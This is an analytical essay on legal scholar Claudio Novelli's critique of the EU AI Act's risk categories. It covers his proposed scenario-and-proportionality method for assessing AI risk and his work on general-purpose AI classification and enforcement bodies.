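# Claudio Novelli on Risk Assessment and General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act

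## Novelli's career, the AI Act's risk categories and his objection to them

Claudio Novelli is a legal scholar who studies how the European Union regulates artificial intelligence, mainly through the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on AI. The Act sorts AI systems into risk categories largely by field of use, such as hiring, policing or education. Novelli and his co-authors, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, argue that regulators should instead assess how dangerous a system is in the particular situation where someone uses it, and they have proposed a method for doing so. Novelli has also written on large language models in EU law, on accountability, and on whether an AI system could hold rights and duties.

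### Career and co-authors

Novelli studied law at Bologna and then, from 2018 to 2022, took a joint doctorate at Bologna and the University of Luxembourg with a thesis on AI and legal personhood. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists Giovanni Sartor as his Bologna supervisor. Sartor builds formal models of how lawyers balance competing values, and Novelli's proposal for the AI Act draws on these models. Novelli then held a postdoctoral post in Bologna's Department of Legal Studies, where he also taught logic and legal argumentation, and he became an international fellow of Yale University's Digital Ethics Center.

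Novelli now seems to be based mainly at Yale. In May 2026 the *Claudio Novelli* profile on Loop, the publisher Frontiers' network for researchers, listed a research position at Yale as his primary post and still included the one at Bologna. His work now also covers the United States. The Yale Digital Ethics Center (2025) announced a paper he wrote with Akriti Gaur and Floridi on the future of AI regulation there.

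Novelli has written nearly all his work on the AI Act with others. He first made the case against the Act's categories in a short 2023 journal column with Federico Casolari and Antonino Rotolo of Bologna, Mariarosaria Taddeo of Oxford, and Floridi. According to a note at the end, Taddeo and Floridi wrote the overview, which contains the objection that the categories are static. Novelli wrote the section proposing a remedy, which adapts a risk model from climate research to AI. Casolari and Rotolo wrote the example about language models, and all five revised and approved the whole column. A year later, *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) gave the argument its full form. It has no such breakdown, so all five share credit for the objection there.

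### What the Act requires, and of whom

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties fall mainly on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use those systems in their own work. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and the employer who buys it is a deployer. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the same four levels of risk that Novelli and his co-authors find in the law.

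| Risk category | Example | What the Act demands | Who bears the duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring | A ban | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 (newest ban: 2 December 2026) |
| High | Software that sorts job applicants' CVs | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, a conformity assessment before sale | Mainly providers, with some duties for deployers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
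| Limited | Chatbots and deepfakes | Disclosure that the user faces a machine, or that the content is artificial | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | Voluntary codes of conduct | Nobody | – |

Providers and deployers of any AI system, whatever its risk category, have a light duty to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. The latest amendments kept this duty in a slightly altered form, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules.

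Most of the law concerns high-risk AI systems, and a system can fall into this category in two ways. The first is by serving as a safety component of a product that is covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside conformity check, as some surgical robots do. The second is by being used in one of the sensitive fields listed in Annex III, which include biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management system under Article 9, govern its training data, keep technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and keep monitoring it after sale. Deployers have duties too, and some must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

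None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Annex III rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and the rules for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. A system already on the market on the relevant date stays outside the high-risk regime until its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

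The delay matters to Novelli's argument because he and his co-authors traced the Act's lack of a detailed method for assessing risk to the absence of technical standards, which would set out how providers could meet each requirement. Two years on, most of those standards do not exist. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published only one harmonised standard for AI providers, on quality management.

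### The objection

The argument starts from how the AI Act assigns risk categories. Article 5 lists forbidden practices and Annex III lists sensitive fields. A system's category is determined by its place on one of those lists, before anyone considers who is using it, on whom, and with what protections.

Novelli and his colleagues also make the factual claim that the same kind of system can be far more dangerous in one setting than in another. Their main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. If the training data are poor and nobody can see how the software reaches its scores, it may keep overestimating the risk for certain ethnic or social groups unnoticed. In a court where the process is transparent, lawyers and officials can find the bad data and fix them. The danger also depends on whether the judge understands what the score means, how exposed the defendant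 already is to discrimination, and which harms other laws, such as data protection rules, already guard against. Their scenario model is meant to combine such factors.

A ban or a heavy duty protects one value but weakens another. Restricting systems that sort people by biometric traits, for example, protects privacy but may reduce public safety. Novelli and colleagues think the legislator settled such trade-offs once, for all cases, with no procedure for revisiting them when the facts turn out differently. Following the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha and her co-authors, they object that the Act treats legal values as if they were technical standards, which a product either meets or fails.

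If all of this is right, the rules will impose heavy duties on some harmless systems because they fall in a listed field, and will leave out some harmful ones because they do not. A provider with no way to get relief from these duties may decide that the EU market is not worth the cost of compliance, and Europeans would then lose whatever good the system would have done.

The premises are plausible, but they do not quite establish the conclusion. Any rule that works by category, such as a speed limit, catches some cases it should have let go. The case against the Act needs evidence that such errors are common or expensive, and Novelli and his colleagues offer worked illustrations but no count of systems in the wrong category. They also concede that broad categories make systems easier to approve and monitor, because everyone can tell from the field of use which rules apply.

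### How the objection fares against the adopted law

Novelli and his co-authors worked from drafts of the AI Act, mainly the European Parliament's compromise text of May 2023 and a consolidated version of January 2024. The law has since changed twice, through final adoption and the Omnibus, and parts of it now look more like what they wanted.

Even the bans, the Act's strictest category, had exceptions in the drafts, which let police use live facial recognition in public places for a limited time in circumstances such as a terrorist attack. The newest ban depends even more on circumstances. It covers AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The provider of an image generator breaks the law if it intended the system for that purpose, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate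 safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such material. The same generator can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on its safeguards and how somebody uses it, which is close to the kind of judgment Novelli is asking for. But the legislators still balanced the competing values in advance. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law, they weighed the ban against freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and judged it proportionate. They left mostly the adequacy of the safeguards to be decided in individual cases.

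Article 6(3) matters more because it removes some systems from the high-risk category. A system listed in Annex III does not count as high-risk if it meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Tools that find duplicate records in a dataset or polish the language of a finished text can qualify for this exemption. The provider makes the assessment, documents it before putting the system on the market and registers the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

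Novelli and his colleagues welcomed an earlier version of this exception but complained that it came without a method. They expected deployers to invoke it, and they also assigned the Article 9 risk management duty to deployers. The adopted Act gives both jobs to providers. This difference affects how well the exception serves their argument, because a provider decides before sale, based on the system's purpose. It does not know which court will use the software, how well trained the judges are or who the defendants will be. The deployer knows most of the facts that make up a risk scenario but has no power under Article 6(3) to move the system into another category.

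The exception is also narrow. Its conditions describe types of task, mostly minor or preparatory ones, and a listed system that profiles individuals always stays high-risk, however carefully it is used. A provider can use the exception to take a listed system out of the high-risk category, but no equivalent clause adds an unlisted system when someone finds a dangerous use for it. The Commission has to amend the list to do that, and it can add new uses only within the fields already there. Novelli and his co-authors criticised this limit in the draft.

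The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the key concepts and give practical examples. The drafts are not binding. According to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission plans to adopt a final version at the end of 2026.

In the Omnibus, the legislators acknowledged that the old definition of "safety component", which is used in the product safety route, risked stretching the high-risk category "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach". The new definition covers only AI whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and it leaves out functions such as convenience or performance tuning. Novelli can fairly cite this as an official admission that a category was too broad. However, the legislators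 responded by narrowing the definition, which can still be applied without assessing concrete situations.

The Act also allows some flexibility within the high-risk category. Article 14 ties the amount of human oversight to the risks, the system's autonomy and its context of use. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider how likely and how large a system's benefits are when it adds a use to Annex III. Describing the Act as closed to any weighing of costs and benefits is therefore no longer accurate, and may never have been.

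The objection that the Act is too strict is therefore considerably weaker, at least for systems that do minor or preparatory work. The objection that it is too lax is almost as strong as before, and so is the central objection that the setting in which a system operates has little influence on its category. The setting can affect what a deployer must do, but it rarely determines which set of rules applies.

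### Ebers's harsher verdict

The legal scholar Martin Ebers concludes that important parts of the adopted text are not truly risk-based, and he shares much of Novelli's diagnosis. Annex III is a closed list that the legislator drew up from the top down, and Ebers thinks Article 6(3) does not fix this because it leaves the burden of proof and the paperwork with the provider. He also points out that the rules can be too lax, since a health-care AI system that falls outside the legal definition of a medical device can escape the high-risk category and still pose real dangers to patients.

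Novelli objects that the categories are too coarse, but Ebers goes further and doubts that anyone had sound reasons for drawing them where they are. The Commission admitted when it proposed the law that solid evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultations. Parliament and the member states then added bans and high-risk uses with little or no justification. Ebers calls the result a largely arbitrary political compromise. If he is right, a finer method of assessment would not help unless someone also collected the data it requires.

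He also objects to an overly broad definition of AI and to overlaps with other EU laws, such as those on machinery. The Omnibus has since partly addressed the overlaps by moving most of the AI requirements for machines into the machinery rules. He would address his other objections with tools the Act already contains, such as guidelines, standards and the Commission's power to amend the lists. Novelli and his co-authors also want to work through the Act's implementation and leave its main text largely unchanged.

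Novelli and Ebers disagree most over fundamental rights. Novelli and his colleagues criticise the Act for treating rights as either respected or violated, and argue that it should weigh degrees of interference. Ebers, drawing on the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, holds that rights do follow a binary logic, in which an activity is either legal or illegal, and that a sliding scale from trivial to serious violations misdescribes them. This view is hard to reconcile with his own call to weigh risks against benefits, but it is also a serious problem for Novelli's method, which depends on grading interferences. The way courts reason about proportionality partly answers the objection. They assess how severe an interference is and how much its aim matters, which are both questions of degree, and then rule the measure lawful or unlawful. Courts therefore grade interferences routinely,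 but Novelli and his co-authors take the much bolder step of attaching numbers to the grades.

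## How the proposed assessment works, and where its numbers fail

The proposed assessment has three steps, with the numbers coming at the end. Novelli and colleagues first describe the situation in which someone uses an AI system, then look up a risk category in a table, and finally check whether that category sacrifices too much of some other value. Their worked example is again the reoffending software, which the draft law of May 2023 would have banned. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), as adopted, bans such software only if it relies solely on profiling or personality traits, and classes law enforcement tools that rely on more than these as high-risk. Legislators therefore had to choose between banning this kind of software and regulating it heavily, and a good method should help with that choice.

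### Building the scenario

The first step borrows from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The IPCC has often explained disaster risk by three determinants. Hazard is the source of harm, such as a flood. Exposure is whatever lies in its path, such as people or buildings, and vulnerability is what makes them easy to harm, such as poverty or missing flood defences. In 2021 Nicholas Simpson and other climate researchers added response, the measures already in place against the harm. They also split each determinant into drivers and mapped how the drivers affect one another.

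In the courtroom, the hazards lie mostly in the software, which may be trained on poor data, be opaque, or produce a score that does not measure the chance of reoffending. The defendant is exposed to these hazards, as are legal values such as equality, the right to a defence and the principle of culpability, which ties punishment to personal guilt. Ethnicity, poverty and little schooling make some defendants more vulnerable, and so does a judge who knows too little about data to question the score. Responses include human oversight, bias checks and rules against predictors, such as postcodes, that can stand in for ethnic or social background.

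Risk drivers can combine in three ways. They aggregate when they arise independently and each adds to the risk, such as a coding mistake and careless supervision. They compound when together they have an effect that neither has alone. For example, bad data and opacity can produce a bias that goes unnoticed. They cascade when one sets off another. For example, opacity can make a system unpredictable and then unmanageable.

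The assessment also includes risks from outside the software. If a wrong score keeps someone in prison too long, the developer or the user may face a lawsuit, and that prospect may deter investors. Regulation also creates risks, which Novelli and his co-authors call ancillary. A ban gives up the software's benefits, and the alternative, perhaps a judge's unaided intuition, can also be wrong.

The method gives assessors a useful list of questions. Hazards and responses determine how likely the harm is, while hazards, exposure and vulnerability determine how severe it would be. But the method has no rule for turning drivers into a particular likelihood or severity, so two careful assessors with the same facts could reach different answers.

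### Reading off the category

The second step places the scenario in a matrix:

| Severity of harm | Likelihood 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
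| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

Novelli and his co-authors concede that others might fill in the cells differently. The column for the lowest likelihoods is the hardest to defend. Suppose the software led judges to wrongly detain one defendant in six. If wrongful detention counts as a serious harm, the software is minimal-risk and subject only to voluntary codes of conduct under the Act. If it counts as a major harm, the software is limited-risk and the main duty is disclosure.

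The likelihood also depends on whether it is measured per interaction or over time. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that a harm can be improbable in any single interaction but very probable over a year. If each score carried a 1% chance of serious harm and the courts scored 500 defendants a year, the chance of at least one such harm would exceed 99%, assuming the cases were independent. The same software would then be rated minimal-risk if assessed per defendant but unacceptable if assessed per year. The 2024 method does not specify which figure to use.

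Novelli and his co-authors assume, without working it out, that the matrix places the reoffending software in the unacceptable category, where the draft had already put it. They carry that result into the last step. Their example therefore never shows a scenario changing a system's category, which is the purpose of the method.

### Weighing the category

The last step uses the proportionality test of Robert Alexy, a German legal theorist. The test has three parts:

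- **Suitability:** the measure must promote at least one value.
- **Necessity:** no alternative may protect that value equally well while doing less harm to the competing one.
- **Proportionality in the narrow sense:** the more the measure harms one value, the more important it must be to satisfy the other.

For the narrow test, Novelli and his co-authors use a simplified version of Alexy's weight formula, which leaves out his factor for how reliable the premises are:

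W = (Ix · Wx) / (Cy · Wy)

The letter x marks the value that the software serves, here public safety, and y marks the value that it endangers, here culpability. The symbols mean the following:

- **Ix** is how strongly the risk category interferes with safety by restricting the software. A ban scores 16, the high-risk category 4, limited risk 2 and minimal risk 1.
- **Cy** is how important it is to protect culpability in this scenario: 16 for major, 4 for severe, 2 for moderate and 1 for light.
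- **Wx** and **Wy** are the abstract weights of safety and culpability, meaning their importance apart from the case, on the same scale.
- **W** is the concrete weight of safety against culpability.

A result above 1 means that safety outweighs culpability, so on an ordinary cost-benefit view the restriction would cost more than it gained. Novelli and his co-authors nevertheless accept any result from 1 to 4, and consider the category too strict above that range and too soft below it. They take the idea from a British rule that requires operators in dangerous industries to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator must keep reducing a risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Costs may therefore exceed benefits, here by up to four to one.

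ALARP explains why there is a margin but not why it ends at 4, a figure that Novelli and his co-authors simply call reasonable. It also gives little guidance on which risks to ban, because it is mainly a rule about how much to spend on reducing tolerable risks, which an operator may run after taking every reasonable precaution. Novelli and his co-authors class banned systems as intolerable risks, which only extraordinary circumstances can justify. ALARP's place in EU law is also uncertain. The European Commission once challenged the British rule as incompatible with EU law on workplace safety, and the Court of Justice dismissed the case without settling the point.

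### Testing the numbers

In the reoffending example, both abstract weights are 4 and so is the importance of protecting culpability. The ban has an interference value of 16:

W = (16 · 4) / (4 · 4) = 4

The ban passes, exactly at the upper limit. The high-risk category has an interference value of 4, so it also passes, exactly at the lower limit: (4 · 4) / (4 · 4) = 1. The formula therefore gives no basis for choosing between them.

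This applies beyond the example. When the abstract weights are equal, they cancel out, and W is Ix divided by Cy. The table gives the result for every combination, with passes in bold.

| Risk category | Cy = 1 (light) | Cy = 2 (moderate) | Cy = 4 (severe) | Cy = 16 (major) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable (Ix = 16) | 16 | 8 | **4** | **1** |
| High (Ix = 4) | **4** | **2** | **1** | 0.25 |
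| Limited (Ix = 2) | **2** | **1** | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Minimal (Ix = 1) | **1** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

Exactly one category passes only when protecting culpability is of major importance. In the other cases, categories tie. The necessity test could break those ties, because a ban is unnecessary if the high-risk rules protect defendants equally well, but Novelli and his co-authors do not apply the test to their example. The formula cannot replace it, since no term measures how well a category protects anyone. For example, Cy is 4 whether the law bans the software or requires only paperwork and oversight.

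The result is also fragile. If protecting culpability is of moderate rather than severe importance, Cy falls from 4 to 2, W rises to 8 and the ban fails. Novelli and his co-authors mention this kind of change as a reason to revise the category, and a method meant to follow the facts should respond to them. But the outcome depends just as much on the spacing of the scale, which uses powers of two but skips 8. If a ban scored 8 instead of 16, W would return to 4 and the ban would pass, even with the same judgments about the software, the defendants and the order of the categories.

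Several errors make the calculation harder to follow. Two other worked examples set Cy at 8, which is not on the scale. The reoffending example assigns 16 to the high-risk category, although 16 stands for a ban. It also describes an interference with legal certainty when the value at stake is safety, and calls 2 light when 2 means moderate. These errors are easy to correct, but a reader who took the high-risk label literally would get 1 instead of 4.

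### Who would use the method

Novelli and his co-authors propose three uses for the assessment, the most ambitious of which is to implement the whole Act through it. The Commission, perhaps through its AI Office, would set the main drivers, the outside risks and the abstract weights for each field, and national authorities would build the scenarios and apply the test. They consider this the least feasible use, because the Act follows the model of product safety law and was already far advanced.

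The method could also help a provider contest a high-risk label under Article 6(3), an option that Novelli and his co-authors would extend to banned systems. Finally, providers of high-risk AI could use the method in the risk management system that Article 9 requires them to run.

The current wording of that article, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, leaves some room for scenarios. Providers must consider foreseeable misuse, the training they can expect deployers to have, and the context in which people will presumably use the system. They must also reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". The article does not define that level, but a balancing test could help define it. The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. These include a judge's inexperience with data, because the provider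 can explain the score's weaknesses, but not unclear liability law or lost investment.

The scenario model probably fits better in the fundamental rights impact assessment, which Novelli and his co-authors mention only briefly. This duty falls on deployers, mainly public bodies and private firms that provide public services, so a court would normally have to carry out an assessment before first using high-risk reoffending software. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the court would have to describe how and how often it will use the software, which groups the software is likely to affect, what harms they face, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. These questions largely overlap with the four determinants. The court must also update its answers when the facts change. The assessment cannot move the software into another risk category,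 so the court could use the scenario model but would not need the matrix.

### Objections and replies

Novelli and his co-authors admit that detailed assessments could at first discourage companies from using or investing in AI. They suggest that the EU list the key drivers for each field, that software automate part of the work, and that a few deployers of less risky systems go first. In the long run, they expect better-fitting rules to save more than the assessments cost, but they don't estimate either amount.

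EU legislators acknowledged in the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that late standards and slow national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Clearer guidance on assessing risk would therefore be of some use. But this method would require the Commission to prepare drivers and weights for every field, and companies could face the same uncertainty while they waited.

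Another worry is that national authorities might treat the same software differently. Novelli and his co-authors reply that risk does vary with context, and that the Commission would supervise the process and the Court of Justice would make the final ruling. This reply is only partly convincing, because the Commission would set the abstract weights and the risk category fixes Ix, but national authorities would still set Cy. In the reoffending example, halving Cy is enough to make the ban fail, so national authorities would control the value that determines the outcome.

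A deeper objection is that rights may not share a common scale. Novelli and his co-authors assume that they do, while accepting that nobody can fix binding values for rights in advance and that attempts to rank EU rights strictly have failed. They say the numbers are there for clarity and assessors could compare the same factors without them. Gasiola and colleagues are more favourable to measurement than many critics, but they see no obvious unit. Money works for property, and in *Bindl v Commission* an EU court awarded €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data, but it makes little sense as a measure of democracy or free expression.

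Gasiola and colleagues therefore suggest ranking interferences as more or less severe, which courts already do when they prefer one right to another. Ranks are easier to justify than amounts, but they cannot be used in the weight formula. The formula multiplies and divides, so it requires a figure for how many times worse one interference is than another, which a ranking does not provide.

Gasiola and colleagues also warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose the way of measuring risk that gives them a lighter category. A company might treat a harm it has never observed as having a probability of zero, and then collect as little data as possible. If the developer of reoffending software never compared its errors across ethnic groups, it would have no record of discrimination and could claim a low likelihood in the matrix. The problem is most serious for the two uses that Novelli and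 his co-authors consider most practical, contesting a label and managing risk internally, because the company would be assessing its own product. With a list of drivers from the Commission, the company would know what to examine but not how to measure it.

As a remedy, Gasiola and colleagues favour assessing severity first and probability afterwards. They argue that the Act already implies this order, since Annex III lists uses with severe potential effects and Article 6(3) then exempts some of them. If a system threatens the core of a fundamental right, a very low probability of harm might justify replacing a ban with high-risk duties, but not freeing the system from regulation. This approach would correct the matrix where it is weakest, for serious harms with a likelihood below 20%. They also recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make it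 harder for a company to choose the most convenient one.

### From weights to rankings

Novelli's later work with colleagues in Bologna relies less on numbers. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025), a chapter Novelli and Sartor co-wrote, returns to the reoffending software and keeps the four determinants. But it drops the weight formula and calls the final balancing "a qualitative judgment".

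Novelli and his colleagues combine two ideas from legal theory. In definitional balancing, whoever resolves a conflict between rights also states a rule for similar cases, as constitutional courts do. In defeasible reasoning, a conclusion holds until new information overturns it. For example, a court might accept the software because it improves public safety, then stop using it when data reveal a systematic bias. This answers the worry about uneven enforcement better than a formula alone, because authorities would also have rules to follow. It also brings Novelli closer to the Act he criticised, since a rule for a type of scenario is itself a category, though narrower than the Act's.

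Near its end, the chapter uses numbers again, in a score based on how the rights rank in each scenario. In a ranking of y rights, the right in position x is worth y/x. The score adds the value of each right that prevails and subtracts the value of each right that the scenario harms. Suppose equality ranks above safety, so equality is worth 2 and safety 1. A court that uses biased software harms equality and lets safety prevail, which gives 1 − 2 = −1. A court that has corrected the data leaves equality unharmed and scores at least 2. To minimise legal risk, the provider would design the software only for the set of scenarios with the highest total, which here excludes the court with biased software.

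This score is more practical than the weight formula in one way, because it can be used to compare actual settings and identify the ones to avoid. But it leaves out likelihood, and it gives a slight harm to equality the same weight as a grave one. Novelli and his co-authors had criticized the Act for treating rights as either respected or violated, and this score has much the same defect.

Novelli has continued to work on measurement. Gasiola and colleagues list *Quantifying Values*, his 2026 paper with R. Sass and E. Zio, among works that propose ways to rate the severity of harm to rights.

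## General-purpose AI: classification, enforcement and generative AI in EU law

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can do many different tasks, including some its developer never planned. The same large language model can summarise a contract, tutor a child or rank job applicants. Novelli and his co-authors think the AI Act's reliance on fields of use is especially weak for these models, because a list of sensitive fields helps only when someone knows what a system is for. If nobody knows how people will use a model, any risk category chosen in advance is arbitrary, since nobody can say which values the model will endanger or how much weight those values deserve.

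### The language-model example

In the 2023 column, Casolari and Rotolo applied the scenario model to a language model built for dialogue, like the one behind ChatGPT, and examined each of the four determinants. The hazards are the model's opacity, the size of its dataset, and training data that are poor or that the developer misuses. Together these can lead to discrimination. The values exposed to harm include copyright in the training texts and the privacy of the people those texts describe. Age, gender, ethnicity, wealth and education can make some people more vulnerable to discrimination or misinformation. Responses include data standards, bias checks, human oversight and differential privacy, which adds random noise to make it harder for attackers to extract facts about individuals.

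Casolari and Rotolo also considered risks outside the model. Poor liability rules could make the model riskier and might even cause the AI market to break down, while strict rules on training data could keep new developers out of the market.

In the example, Casolari and Rotolo assign no likelihood or severity and do not say which risk category the model belongs in. The matrix and the weight formula came only a year later. A bigger problem is that the example has no deployer, particular users or purpose, so it is hardly a scenario. Without a specified use, the model's benefits are hard to identify, and the only one they suggest weighing against the harms is public safety, an odd choice for a chatbot.

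The method works better once the model has a specific use. A school that lets pupils ask the model about their homework knows their ages and whether a teacher checks the answers. But a developer may supply the same model to thousands of deployers and cannot write a scenario for each. Some hazards, such as poor training data, arise before any deployer is involved. A scenario method therefore still needs rules for the developer.

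### How the Act classifies models

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models and their uses separately. A hiring tool that runs on a language model is high-risk because hiring is on the Annex III list, whoever made the model. Regardless of how the model is used, its provider must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

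The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models because it treats these models as a source of systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that can spread through the many products built on them. These providers must test their models, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

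The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic arithmetic steps. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.02 × 10^25, and the presumption would apply.

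Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI in EU law*, object that computing power is a poor measure of danger because it leaves out the quality of the training, the setting in which people use the model and how models might interact. They add that models with a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power can be just as risky, citing OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020. Developers also keep getting better performance out of smaller models.

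The last point is the strongest, because a fixed threshold will miss more and more capable models as training becomes more efficient. The comparison with GPT-3 is weaker. A small model can discriminate or leak private data as badly as a large one, but systemic risk mainly concerns things like help with weapons or cyberattacks, where GPT-3 is far less capable than current models. Exceeding the threshold also creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold, using criteria that include test results and the number of users.

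Novelli and colleagues would add context of use to the criteria for classifying models. In hiring, they distinguish a language model that helps screen CVs from one that conducts automated interviews, where bias may be more common and human oversight less effective. They would also consider exempting models used in low-risk areas, such as video games, from the stricter liability rules. Both ideas make more sense for a finished product than for a model, because a provider that sells access to everyone cannot promise that its model will be used only in video games.

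The disagreement depends on where the harm comes from. The rules should depend on the deployer's situation if harm comes mostly from careless or unsuitable use. But if it comes from what a model can do regardless of who uses it, the rules have to apply to the developer and use some measure of capability. The Act assumes that harm comes from both, which seems right, although computing power is only a rough measure of capability.

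Novelli and colleagues also misdescribe the rules for open models, whose parameters anyone can download, when they write that providers of these models need only meet the documentation duties. The adopted Act waives most of those duties but still requires a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. It gives no exemption to open models with systemic risk.

### Scenarios in the Code of Practice

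The duties for GPAI providers have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed it.

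The Code uses scenarios in its chapter on safety and security. A company first identifies the systemic risks of its model and then develops scenarios for each one, such as the model helping someone attack a power grid. It uses the scenarios to model the risk and to estimate, in words or numbers, how probable and severe the harm would be. Finally, it compares the estimate with limits it set in advance and decides whether to go ahead.

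Novelli's method follows a similar order, but scenario analysis is common in many safety fields, so the resemblance is not evidence that he influenced the Code. The Code also covers only systemic risks, and its scenarios do not change a model's legal category. The company writes the scenarios and sets the limits itself, which could allow the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn about.

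### Who enforces the Act

*A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) describes the bodies that check these assessments and proposes changes to those bodies. Philipp Hacker is a legal scholar at the European University Viadrina, and another co-author, Jarle Trondal, is a political scientist who studies EU agencies.

| Body | Who belongs to it | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
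| AI Office | Staff of the Commission's digital department | Supervises GPAI models and prepares the Commission's decisions |
| AI Board | One representative of each member state | Advises the Commission and coordinates national authorities |
| Scientific Panel | Independent experts | Advises on GPAI and alerts the AI Office to systemic risks |
| Advisory Forum | Companies, civil society groups and academics | Advises the Board and the Commission |
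| Notifying authorities | National officials | Approve and monitor the bodies that check high-risk systems before sale |
| Market surveillance authorities | National officials | Investigate systems on the market and can demand documents and, if necessary, source code |

The most far-reaching proposal is to turn the AI Office into a separate agency, like the European Medicines Agency, with power to make binding decisions. At present the Office is part of a Commission department, whose management plan shapes its priorities and resources. The Act requires national authorities to have enough qualified staff, but Novelli and colleagues found no equivalent rule for the Office. They also worry that the Commission can withhold documents to protect commercial interests and that outsiders may never learn how the Office influenced a decision.

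An agency could drift away from EU policy or define its job too narrowly. Novelli and colleagues respond, drawing partly on Trondal's own research, that EU agencies tend to stay close to the Commission department in their field. They also suggest that the Commission keep a unit that monitors the agency and overlaps with its work. This would require two teams of AI experts, though they expect the Office to struggle to recruit one.

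They would also merge the Scientific Panel with the Advisory Forum, because the two have similar jobs and the Panel's advice reaches the Board only through the AI Office, which has no vote there. But the merged body would be less independent than the Panel. Panel members must have no ties to AI providers, whereas the Forum includes industry, and Novelli and colleagues themselves describe it as an institutionalised form of lobbying. The merger would give companies a place in the group whose alerts can lead the Commission to impose stricter duties on them. The fallback proposal, a joint annual report, avoids this problem.

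The proposed coordination hub is meant to address disagreements between regulators. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT, and no other authority in the EU followed. Novelli and colleagues expect similar conflicts over AI in health care, where the AI Office might stress a system's medical benefits while the European Data Protection Board stresses its use of patients' data. All the relevant bodies would decide collectively through the hub, but Novelli and colleagues do not explain who would prevail if the bodies still disagreed.

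The last major proposal would let the AI Board correct national decisions. The European Data Protection Board can already settle disputes between national privacy authorities, a power that proved important when Ireland's authority made contentious rulings on large technology companies. Novelli and colleagues worry most about facial recognition in countries where democracy is weakening, since a government could use it against protesters. A stronger check at EU level would help, but the AI Board may be the wrong body for it. Governments appoint its members, who may hesitate to overrule one another, whereas the data protection board consists mainly of independent regulators.

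The EU has centralised some control in another way. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office now does more than its work on models. It also enforces the bans and transparency rules for AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and for AI built into very large online platforms. It has also opened a complaint tool for the public. Novelli and colleagues had feared that people harmed by AI might have no right to complain to a regulator, but the adopted Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority.

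### The forecasts and the first months of enforcement

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over GPAI providers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and to use its powers when these are not enough.

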